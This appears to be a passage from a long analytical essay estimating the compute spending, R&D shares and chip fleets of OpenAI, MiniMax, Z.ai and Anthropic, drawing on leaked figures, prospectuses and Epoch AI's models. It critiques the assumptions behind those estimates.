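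In 2025, 55% of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft. The same share in 2024 would be $4.3 billion, though the true figure could be a little higher because by 2025 OpenAI was also buying compute from other companies. Applying Microsoft's 81% share of cost of revenue to 2024 gives another $2.1 billion. That amount may include Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's revenue as well as server costs, so $1.8 billion for inference fits reasonably well. Together, these amounts suggest a bill of about $6.4 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The closeness is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the proportions stayed the same while OpenAI's costs nearly tripled.

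Epoch AI now lists OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2024 as $6.8 billion. That is exactly the sum of $3 billion, $2 billion and $1.8 billion, so it may repeat the earlier estimate, including its two-year assumption, rather than independently confirm it.

### The Azure figures that don't fit

An earlier leak is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reported, from documents he had seen, that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion in 2024 on inference with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, about twice the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. The quarterly amounts were $547 million, $748 million, $1.0 billion and $1.47 billion. A bad projection for the last quarter can't explain the gap, because spending had already reached $2.3 billion in the first three. Zitron's documents did not cover training spending, and both companies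 declined to comment to the Financial Times.

The leak also conflicts with the audited accounts. It shows OpenAI spending $8.67 billion on Azure inference in the first nine months of 2025, but the accounts show only $6.05 billion paid to Microsoft under cost of revenue for the whole year. OpenAI may book much of its inference as research. Research on reasoning models involves a lot of inference because the models generate many attempted answers during training, and staff use the models too. Alternatively, the Azure documents may measure something other than what OpenAI paid.

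The same documents give some support to that second reading. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which has a 20% revenue share, imply 2024 revenue of at least $2.47 billion, well short of the audited $3.7 billion. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* suggests the payments are net of money Microsoft sends back to OpenAI. If the revenue figures need that kind of adjustment, the inference figures may as well.

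The dispute matters less for estimating training compute than it seems to. In the next table, the cost of final runs stays at $480 million while the R&D compute they are compared with varies.

| Basis for R&D compute in 2024 | Amount | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| $6.8 billion total, less the Azure inference figure | $3.0 billion | 16% |
| Research compute taken at $1 billion, without doubling | $4.0 billion | 12% |
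| Microsoft's 2025 share, applied to the 2024 accounts | $4.3 billion | 11% |
| Epoch AI, two-year amortisation | $5.0 billion | 10% |
| Epoch AI, four-year amortisation | $7.0 billion | 7% |
| The whole research and development line | $7.8 billion | 6% |

The cost of GPT-4.5 is about as uncertain as the cloud bill. If OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, raising the estimate for GPT-4.5 from $200 million to $750 million raises the share that went to released models' final runs from 6% to 17%. That share was plausibly between roughly 5% and 20%. A public prospectus might not make the boundary between research and serving much clearer. Anthropic does not disclose in its prospectus how it divides its compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

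All of these totals exclude Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. When Microsoft sold access to the models through Azure, it paid for the servers and passed 20% of the revenue to OpenAI. Holmes, in *TikTok Spending Drove Microsoft’s Booming AI Business*, reported that these sales were running at $1 billion a year in March 2024, with nearly a quarter coming from TikTok. If half the revenue went on servers, Microsoft was spending $500 million a year on inference outside OpenAI's bill, not counting its Copilot products. Epoch AI's high estimate for Microsoft-hosted inference is 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. This omission doesn't affect the R&D figure, but it makes OpenAI's inference look smaller than that of a developer that pays for such servers itself.

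Cash figures would have misled an outsider much more. Zitron cites The Information's report that OpenAI burned about $340 million in the first half of 2024. Even if half of the year's revenue had come in by June, cash costs for those six months would have been only about $2.2 billion, while audited costs for the full year reached $12.5 billion. Costs were rising, so less than half of them fell in the first half, but non-cash payments probably explain a lot of the gap. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the audited accounts, cites a person familiar with them who counted Microsoft compute credits among OpenAI's 2025 non-cash expenses. A developer that pays partly in credits can use a lot of compute that doesn't show up in its cash spending.

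### GPT-5: a bigger bill and a smaller run

An analyst who accepted all of the 2024 figures could use them to predict the training compute of OpenAI's next flagship model. Microsoft received $10.59 billion from OpenAI for research and development in 2025, about 2.1 times Epoch AI's figure for all R&D compute in 2024. If the final training run had grown in proportion to this spending, it would have taken about 5.6e26 FLOP.

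Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, so the prediction would be more than double the actual figure. According to Epoch AI, developers until recently typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from its main body of text, as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, pre-training that would have cost $200 million now costs $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. If GPT-5 had saved that much, the analyst's prediction would be about 20 times the actual figure.

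OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on larger models take longer and cost more, and good post-training data was scarce. It was also under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI instead did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. That would increase spending on experiments and shrink the final run, which fits the rise in R&D compute spending from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The audited payments to Microsoft suggest that the projection was, if anything, too low.

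The claim about GPT-5 is still an inference from costs and incentives, without a chip count or a training duration to support it. It also depends on what counts as GPT-5's training compute, as Epoch AI itself points out. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs to GPT-5. How much to include is a choice, and including a large share could erase the difference in compute between the two models.

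Using the total bill instead of the R&D part would not have helped. The total rose from $6.8 billion to a reported $16.3 billion, but part of that growth came from more people using ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. If final training runs took the same share of total compute spending as in 2024, they would come to $3.5 billion, but the experience with GPT-5 gives little reason to expect that share to hold.

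## MiniMax and Z.ai: what share of research spending goes into released models

The 10% share for OpenAI describes one company in one year, and it depends on a guess about how OpenAI spreads its research costs. The same calculation is possible for two smaller Chinese developers whose spending is better documented. Shanghai-based MiniMax makes text models, the Hailuo video generator, and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Beijing-based Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM family of models. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in early January 2026, and their prospectuses disclosed what they spent on R&D compute.

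They also publish most of their models, so an outsider can estimate the final training runs without using the spending figures. Denain and Wu (2026) did this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI's newsletter, and found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

### What the two companies disclosed

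In its draft prospectus, MiniMax divides its cloud bill by purpose. It counts the cost of answering users' requests as cost of sales, and the cost of training models, testing new designs, running large-scale evaluations and building early prototypes as research and development. This split is clearer than the one in OpenAI's leaked figures.

| Period | R&D compute | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $47.2 million | $4.1 million |
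| 2024 | $140.6 million | $26.0 million |
| January–September 2024 | $103.1 million | $18.4 million |
| January–September 2025 | $142.4 million | $38.0 million |
| October 2024–September 2025 (calculated) | $179.9 million | $45.6 million |

The bill should cover nearly all of MiniMax's compute, because the company has no training clusters of its own. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, it rents from various Chinese and Singapore-based suppliers.

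Z.ai's figure is less complete. Denain and Wu put its R&D compute at $216 million for July 2024 to June 2025, converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, but that covers only fees to outside suppliers. Z.ai also owns and leases some servers, and its prospectus doesn't give separate spending for the ones used for research. If some final runs took place on those servers, the 12.3% is too high, because Denain and Wu counted the runs but left out the cost of the servers.

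The error is probably small. Z.ai recorded 270 million yuan (about $38 million) of depreciation on property and equipment in 2024. Even if all of it came from research computers, R&D compute spending would rise to about $254 million and the share would fall to 10.5%.

### How Denain and Wu priced the final runs

A company pays for a model's compute before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compared one year of each company's spending with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they matched spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

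Denain and Wu took most of the models' training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into GPU-hours and then into dollars. They used the rated speed of the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Because of these slower parts, they assumed a utilisation of only 15–35% for pre-training and for fine-tuning on example answers. They priced each GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

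At the midpoints of both ranges (23% and $2.12), 1e24 FLOP costs about $2.6 million. At the 40% and $2 used above for most of OpenAI's models, it costs $1.4 million.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed, uses chips less efficiently. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5–20%, but its appendix gives 1–10%. The appendix describes the simulation itself, so the results are more likely based on its range. If reinforcement learning made up 5% of a model's operations, switching from the main text's range to the appendix's would raise the model's estimated cost by 23%.

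A smaller oddity concerns MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu used a speed of 1.513e15 FLOP/s, about 1.5 times the 16-bit speed, although the H100's ratings imply twice. This makes their cost estimate for M2 about 30% higher than it would be at the higher rating.

Each of the simulation's 50,000 draws picked one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model, on the reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This keeps the uncertainty in the total from shrinking artificially. Suppose a company trained four models of equal cost, each uncertain by a factor of two. The total is also uncertain by a factor of two if all four share the same error, but by a factor of only about 1.4 if the errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel.

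Denain and Wu's intervals are probably too narrow. Uncertainty about utilisation and price alone produces a 90% interval of about a factor of two either way. Their interval for MiniMax without its Hailuo models is a factor of 1.9, which leaves no room for errors in the FLOP counts. They sampled FLOP only for models with missing information and otherwise took the database's value as given, although even an entry labelled Confident can be wrong by a factor of three.

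The choice of chip is also uncertain, at least for Z.ai. The company says it relied on no goods or technology covered by US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. That is hard to reconcile with training on H800s, unless chips rented from a cloud provider don't count.

### Which bill the MiniMax share uses

Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $141 million, but MiniMax's own figures for the months they chose add up to $179.9 million. They seem to have mistakenly used the total for calendar year 2024, which was $140.6 million.

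The 22.6% figure was probably calculated from the correct bill, $180 million, rather than $141 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share by 10.4 percentage points, to 12.2%. On a $180 million bill, that drop is about $19 million, close to the $18 million that Denain and Wu estimate for the main Hailuo model. On a $141 million bill, it would be only $15 million. If the calculation did use the smaller bill, correcting it would lower MiniMax's share to 17.7%. The rest of this section uses $180 million.

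The one-quarter lag is a guess, but changing it by a quarter would have little effect on the compute bill. MiniMax spent about $38 million on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024 and an average of $47 million a quarter over the next three, so moving the window by one quarter would change the bill by only about 5%. A bigger risk is that a large model falls just outside the release window, which could remove a good part of the final-run total.

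### One video model accounts for most of the difference

MiniMax has not published the training compute for its video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that this compute cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. That median is about 40% of their total for all of MiniMax's 2025 models.

The models other than Hailuo 02 cost roughly $22 million together. Final runs took 15% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million, and 41% if it cost $51 million. The headline figure of 22.6% therefore depends largely on the cost of one model that outsiders know little about.

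Denain and Wu think $18 million is reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter to their business. The revenue share is weak evidence for this figure. It covers only the first nine months of 2025, and MiniMax presumably did some of the work on Hailuo 02 in 2024, when Hailuo's share was 7.7%. Revenue also doesn't measure how many operations a video model takes to train.

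Excluding the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share has a median of 12.2% and a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, much closer to the shares for Z.ai and OpenAI. But this excludes Hailuo's final training runs while still counting its experiments in total research spending, so it understates the share for the other models. If Hailuo accounted for a third of research spending, in line with its share of revenue, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

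### A share of spending is not a share of FLOP

All of these percentages compare dollars. A dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer useful operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because researchers' chips sit idle between jobs and during debugging, or run code that fails. Engineers work harder to keep the chips busy during a large final run.

Suppose that experiments got half as many operations from each dollar as the final runs did. The final runs' share of all R&D operations would then be:

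| Company | Share of R&D compute spending | Share of R&D FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% |

The factor of two is only an illustration, and nobody outside these companies has measured the real one. But a claim that "90% of research compute goes on experiments" could be accurate as a share of spending and still be well off as a share of the arithmetic operations performed.

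### Does catching up explain the difference?

Denain and Wu consider one explanation for why the shares differ. A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, while a company behind it can learn this from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models. The follower should therefore need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction. Denain and Wu also cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Z.ai doesn't fit, because it is also behind the frontier but its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which hints that Z.ai learned from Claude too, though a model could pick that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive,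 which seems right with only three companies.

This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because MiniMax's lead depends on the estimate for Hailuo 02 and on the low utilisation assumed for H800s. If MiniMax and Z.ai had reached 40% utilisation, the shares of their spending that went into final runs would fall to about 13% and 7%. OpenAI's share would barely change, because Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, by far its largest item, from chip-hours, which doesn't require a utilisation figure. MiniMax's share would then be close to OpenAI's, and Z.ai's would be lower than OpenAI's, even though Z.ai is supposed to be following OpenAI.

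The finding that experiments cost more than final runs is more robust. Even if Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, more than half of MiniMax's R&D compute spending went elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses the two companies to argue that followers still have to pay for many experiments of their own, and the data support that much.

### From a company's bill to a training run

An outsider who knows only a company's R&D compute bill might estimate its final-run spending by multiplying the bill by one of these shares. One way to test this method is to predict each company's final-run spending from the geometric mean of the other two companies' shares.

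| Company | Share predicted from the other two | Predicted spending on final runs | Estimated spending | Predicted ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16.7% | $830 million | $480 million | 1.7 |
| MiniMax | 10.9% | $20 million | $41 million | 0.5 |
| Z.ai | 14.7% | $32 million | $27 million | 1.2 |

An error of up to a factor of two is tolerable for this kind of work, and much smaller than older evidence would give. Cottier and colleagues' ratio of 2.2, which was far off for OpenAI, would also overstate final-run spending by a factor of two at MiniMax and almost four at Z.ai. For a whole company, the divisor is more like 4 to 10. But this is a weak test, because the "estimated" column contains estimates too, and three companies are too few to show how far a fourth might differ.

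The result is also a total for every model the company released that year, so estimating the largest single run means guessing its share of that total. GPT-4.5 accounted for more than 80% of OpenAI's total, while Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's. Combining the extremes of both ranges suggests the largest run could be anywhere from 4% to 19% of R&D compute spending.

Denain and Wu's shares for the Chinese companies already assume that 1e24 FLOP costs about $2.6 million. An analyst who applies one of those shares to a bill should convert the resulting dollars back to FLOP at the same rate, so that an error in the assumed utilisation or price largely cancels out. Switching to $1.4 million, the cost at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, would nearly double the FLOP estimate without justification.

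Later results from both companies show how easily the method becomes unreliable when compute spending isn't listed separately. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reports that MiniMax lost 12.76 billion yuan in 2025, about $1.8 billion. That is ten times the company's annual spending on R&D compute, and most of the loss was probably unrelated to compute. In the first nine months of 2025, $313 million of MiniMax's $512 million loss came from revaluing the shares that early investors held.

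Z.ai's research spending figures are more usable. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports R&D expenses of 3.18 billion yuan for 2025, up 44.9%, and attributes the rise to staff, share-based pay and compute fees. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists another 2.13 billion yuan (about $296 million at the same exchange rate), up 33.6% from a year earlier.

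To estimate spending on final runs from R&D spending, an outsider first has to subtract salaries. Compute fees made up about 53% of Z.ai's R&D expenses in the period that Denain and Wu studied, and 79% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of 2025. If Z.ai's past proportions still held in the first half of 2026, it would have spent about $157 million on R&D compute, including $19 million on final runs, or roughly 7e24 FLOP. If MiniMax's proportions applied instead, Z.ai would have spent $53 million on final runs, or roughly 2e25 FLOP.

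Z.ai's own history is the better guide, but only if the company still divides its compute as it did a year earlier. OpenAI's division apparently changed between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

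## OpenAI in 2025: power and spending used to estimate the same fleet

The estimates of OpenAI's compute so far all start from money. Estimates for 2025 can also start from electrical power, because OpenAI has disclosed how much its computers can draw. Epoch AI built one model of OpenAI's fleet from the power figures and another from the cloud bills. For the end of 2025, the power model gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the cloud-bill model gives 1.64 million, a difference of 6%. The gap is much larger for the end of 2024, when the power model gives 384,000 and the cloud-bill model gives 506,000.

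### What OpenAI disclosed

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). She used the figures to argue that revenue rises with compute, and did not say whether they meant IT power or facility power. An OpenAI chart that Epoch AI reproduces labels them "ending GW", so they are year-end values, and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate. Epoch AI also measured the chart's bars, but their heights match the rounded labels and add no precision.

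### Turning 1.9 GW into chips

The power model first corrects the disclosed figure for three possible errors.

| Step | Middle value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figure | 1,900 MW | – |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT power or facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own number | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
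| H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The second correction is lopsided because Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that the figure is facility power, in which case it divides by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. It favours IT power partly because technology companies usually quote it, and partly because the facility reading would give a surprisingly low fleet of just over a million H100-equivalents. The latter reason is weaker than it sounds, since the estimate only gets that low with a PUE near 1.7. With the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies, the fleet would be about 1.5 million.

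Epoch AI then has to guess which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents compute under long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips and that each year's new megawatts power the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. If H100s accounted for 60% of the power needed by the chips Nvidia sold in some period, Epoch AI assigns them 60% of the megawatts OpenAI added shortly afterward.

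The number of chips is the total power divided by the installed power per chip, which is, as earlier, 1,453 W for an H100 and 2,090 W for a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Both figures include an overhead factor of 1.14 for other IT equipment, which ranges from 1.00 to 1.35 in the model. OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100-equivalents if all 1,950 MW went to H100s, and 2.36 million if it all went to GB200s.

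Epoch AI's estimate falls in between, with about three chips from the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) for every two Blackwells. With that mix, the fleet was roughly 1.1 million physical chips. The mix also explains how power could grow 3.2 times in 2025 while computing capacity grew 4.5 times.

The timing of the switch to Blackwell matters a lot because the switch was quick. By January 2026, the B300 (also a Blackwell chip) brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Uncertainty about the lag alone moves the estimate between 0.83 and 1.16 times its central value. The accuracy and overhead factors contribute about 15% each, and all three combined give a factor of about 1.3 either way, which accounts for nearly the whole interval. Rounding has little effect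 at 1.9 GW.

This all assumes that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's average customer. A buyer of its size might have received Blackwells sooner, in which case 1.74 million would be too low.

### From a year's bill to a year-end rate

The spending model starts from cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing a yearly bill by 8,760 hours and by the hourly price per chip gives the average number of chips in use that year. For a fleet growing this fast, that average is far below the number in use on 31 December.

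Suppose OpenAI's spending rose smoothly at the pace implied by the two totals, which is 2.4 times a year. The quarterly bills for 2025 would then have been about $2.9 billion, $3.5 billion, $4.4 billion and $5.5 billion. They add up to $16.3 billion, but the last quarter alone is worth $22 billion a year, and by the final day the rate is higher still:

**year-end rate = yearly bill × g × ln g ÷ (g − 1)**

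Here *g* is the growth in the spending rate over the year. With *g* = 2.4 the multiplier is 1.5, so the rate at the end of 2025 was about $24.4 billion a year. The same curve gives $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024.

Epoch AI divides its year-end spending rates by the GPU-hour prices at the time. If growth was smooth, its medians correspond to about $2.30 per H100e-hour at the end of 2024 and $1.70 at the end of 2025. At $1.70, the year-end rate would pay for 1.64 million H100-equivalents and the whole-year bill for 1.09 million, so using the whole-year bill instead would have understated the fleet by a third.

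The curve is a guess at how spending grew, and later evidence suggests it was too flat. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is 3.1 times the 2025 bill. A smooth curve through both figures puts spending at the end of 2025 at an annual rate of about $27 billion, which implies a fleet of 1.8 million at the same price.

### Why the results differ more for 2024

| | Power model | Spending model |
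|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5 times | 3.2 times |

The intervals overlap heavily, so Epoch AI's description of the 2024 results as reasonably consistent is fair. But the difference matters when measuring growth, because the two models imply different growth rates even though their estimates of OpenAI's final fleet are similar.

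Rounding alone can't explain the gap, because even 0.65 GW would raise the power estimate only to about 416,000. The chip mix can't explain it either, since 506,000 H100s would need about 735 MW, and the older A100s do less work per watt. The two figures are consistent only if the overhead factor is at its minimum of 1.00, which lowers the requirement to 645 MW.

The remaining inputs are the bill and the price. The $6.8 billion bill for 2024 probably includes Epoch AI's doubling of the research charge. Without that doubling, the bill would be $5.8 billion and the fleet about 460,000. The bill may have been even smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a reported 2025 bill of over $15 billion as around three times the 2024 figure, which implies roughly $5 billion for 2024 and a fleet of about 420,000.

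The estimate also depends on how spending grew over time. If OpenAI's spending rate rose in 2025 as fast as its power did, it was only $8.7 billion a year at the start of 2025, enough for 430,000 H100-equivalents at $2.30 an hour. But given the 2024 bill, that starting rate implies that spending grew only 1.7-fold during 2024, while power tripled. Revenue growth doesn't settle the question because the sources disagree. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that revenue rose sixfold, from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month a year later, whereas Friar's annualised figures ($6 billion and over $20 billion) show a rise of a little over three times.

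Old prices probably explain the 2024 gap better. For 384,000 H100-equivalents to cost $10.2 billion a year, OpenAI would have to be paying $3.03 an hour for each. New one-year rentals had fallen to the low $2s by then, but $3 was normal in 2023, and a company on a long contract keeps paying the price it signed at. If OpenAI was still paying that rate on its old chips at the end of 2025, and was spending $27 billion a year in total, the chips it added that year cost about $1.42 per H100e-hour. That fits the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found in August 2025. Old contracts could therefore explain the whole 2024 gap and still be consistent with the 2025 result, although nobody outside has seen those contracts. Cloud bills may also cover things other than AI chips, which would help explain the gap too.

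Epoch AI prefers the power model for both years because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, while the spending model needs extra assumptions to convert a yearly total into a year-end rate. This seems right for 2024. The spending figure for that year is partly a guess, and the model divides it by a price that OpenAI may not have been paying, so the result is poor evidence against the 0.6 GW that OpenAI disclosed.

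### How much the 2025 agreement is worth

If the two methods were independent, the 90% intervals above suggest their medians would typically differ by about 20%, but they differ by only 6%. Some of that closeness is luck, and some may come from how Epoch AI interpreted the power figures. Epoch AI explains in a note to its May 2026 newsletter that it took OpenAI's figures as IT power partly because this agreed better with its estimate from GPU-hours. Since the spending evidence influenced how Epoch AI read the power evidence, the match doesn't fully count as independent confirmation.

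The facility reading would lower the result by no more than about 30%, and even a fleet of 1.2 million would fall inside the spending model's interval. The spending evidence was too imprecise to help much in deciding which reading is correct.

Both methods also depend on numbers from inside OpenAI. The power figures come from its finance chief, and the bills mostly from press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, the database that collects such bills, warns that no single data point is completely reliable. Still, the two sets of numbers reached the public by different routes, and the audited 2025 accounts give some outside support for the larger bill of $16.3 billion. They show about $16.6 billion going to Microsoft under cost of revenue and R&D. The match is loose, because the payments may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and they leave out what OpenAI paid other suppliers.

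Both methods rely on Nvidia's rated chip speeds, but they are more independent than this suggests, because a wrong guess about the mix of chip generations would affect them very differently. SemiAnalysis's prices were $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which does the work of 2.53 H100s, so an H100-equivalent cost about $1.30 an hour either way. The spending estimate is therefore much the same whichever of the two OpenAI rented, while the power estimate could change by up to 75%. The agreement between the two estimates at the end of 2025 is decent evidence that Epoch AI's assumed mix isn't badly wrong.

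Averaging the two results as if they were fully independent, with more weight on the narrower one, would give 1.70 million with an interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million. This interval is only slightly narrower than the power model's alone, and the small gain in precision isn't worth claiming because the two results rely on some of the same evidence.

In its annual filing, Nvidia says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue in the year to January 2026 by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which Friar calls "a research and deployment company". Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a fleet of 1.74 million would be about 13% of them. But Nvidia doesn't say whether "meaningful" means more than 10%, and a fleet of one million or 2.5 million would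 be equally consistent with its statement.

### What the fleet figure leaves out

The 1.74 million figure counts the chips available to OpenAI, although Epoch AI describes it as compute "used". The model does not adjust for idle time. The figure also probably excludes the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which would leave about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of the year. If they all trained a single model for 90 days, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.7e27 FLOP, about ten times the estimate for GPT-4.5. This is a very loose upper bound on what the R&D half could do in three months, because OpenAI's compute was spread over many sites and final training runs use only a small part of its R&D compute. Even an exact count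 of the fleet would not have shown an outsider that GPT-5, released while the fleet was growing, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

### Figures for 2026

OpenAI's more recent statements have been about money and suppliers. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in August, gave no power figure but named AWS, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among OpenAI's partners. It also described Jalapeño, the company's first chip of its own for inference. Epoch AI could reasonably ignore hardware other than Nvidia's for 2025, but doing so is harder to defend for 2026.

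In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a presentation to investors had raised OpenAI's planned compute spending from $600 billion to $856 billion in five months. Neither sum can be used to estimate the chips in use today, for the same reason that Meta's contract with CoreWeave couldn't. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year, which is at least consistent with the $50 billion budget.

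Both methods can be extended to the end of 2026 using that budget and outside power forecasts. If OpenAI spends $50 billion and its spending rate triples over the year, the annual rate in December will be about $83 billion, enough for 5.6 million H100-equivalents at $1.70 an hour. Epoch AI cites power forecasts of 5 to 6 GW. At 5.5 GW, with GB200s filling all the new capacity, the fleet would be about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates are close again, but GPU-hour prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, and if OpenAI paid that increase on everything it rents, the spending estimate would drop to 4.3 million.

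A public prospectus would at least replace the reported figures for OpenAI's bills with figures the company has filed. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, but according to Tom's Hardware its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the listing won't come this year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) expects it in the new year.

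## Anthropic: rented chips from several suppliers, then a public prospectus

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already published a prospectus, while OpenAI has put its own off. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results. Earlier press figures for Anthropic's compute bill turned out to be close. But the prospectus gives no power figures or breakdown by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware, so outsiders still have to estimate the size of the fleet.

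### The evidence before the filing

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The main evidence on power was a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Another source of evidence was Project Rainier, a group of data centres in which Amazon supplies Anthropic with Trainium2, a chip Amazon designed. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, with an IT power of over 600 MW.

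For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure and worked from spending. Smooth growth between the two yearly bills would put the spending rate at the end of 2024 at about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI thought it more likely that growth had sped up during 2025, which lowers the rate to about $3.6 billion. It then divided by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, slightly below the going rate for one-year rentals, because Anthropic probably had long-term discounts and some cheaper chips:

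**$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e**

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000.

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI worked from the 1.4 GW. It allowed a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, because the figure is a competitor's estimate and might describe facility power. It assumed that Trainium2 chips used 52% of the power and supplied 754 H100e per megawatt, while Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs used the rest and supplied 977. The average comes to 865:

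**1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e**

Here the interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million.

Project Rainier supports only part of this estimate. Amazon also has a large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, which at least one industry analyst attributes to Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that the two campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2. The model's Trainium2 portion, about 545,000 H100e, falls in that range, but Epoch AI chose the 52% share with Rainier's size in mind, so the match is expected. The other 645,000 or so H100e account for the rest of the 1.4 GW, and no evidence from a comparable campus supports them.

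Amazon's disclosures at least rule out a fleet made up entirely of Trainium2 chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, for all its customers and its own use. Epoch AI estimates that they would draw about 1.2 GW, which is less than the memo's figure for Anthropic alone.

### 42% of OpenAI's bill and about 75% of its power

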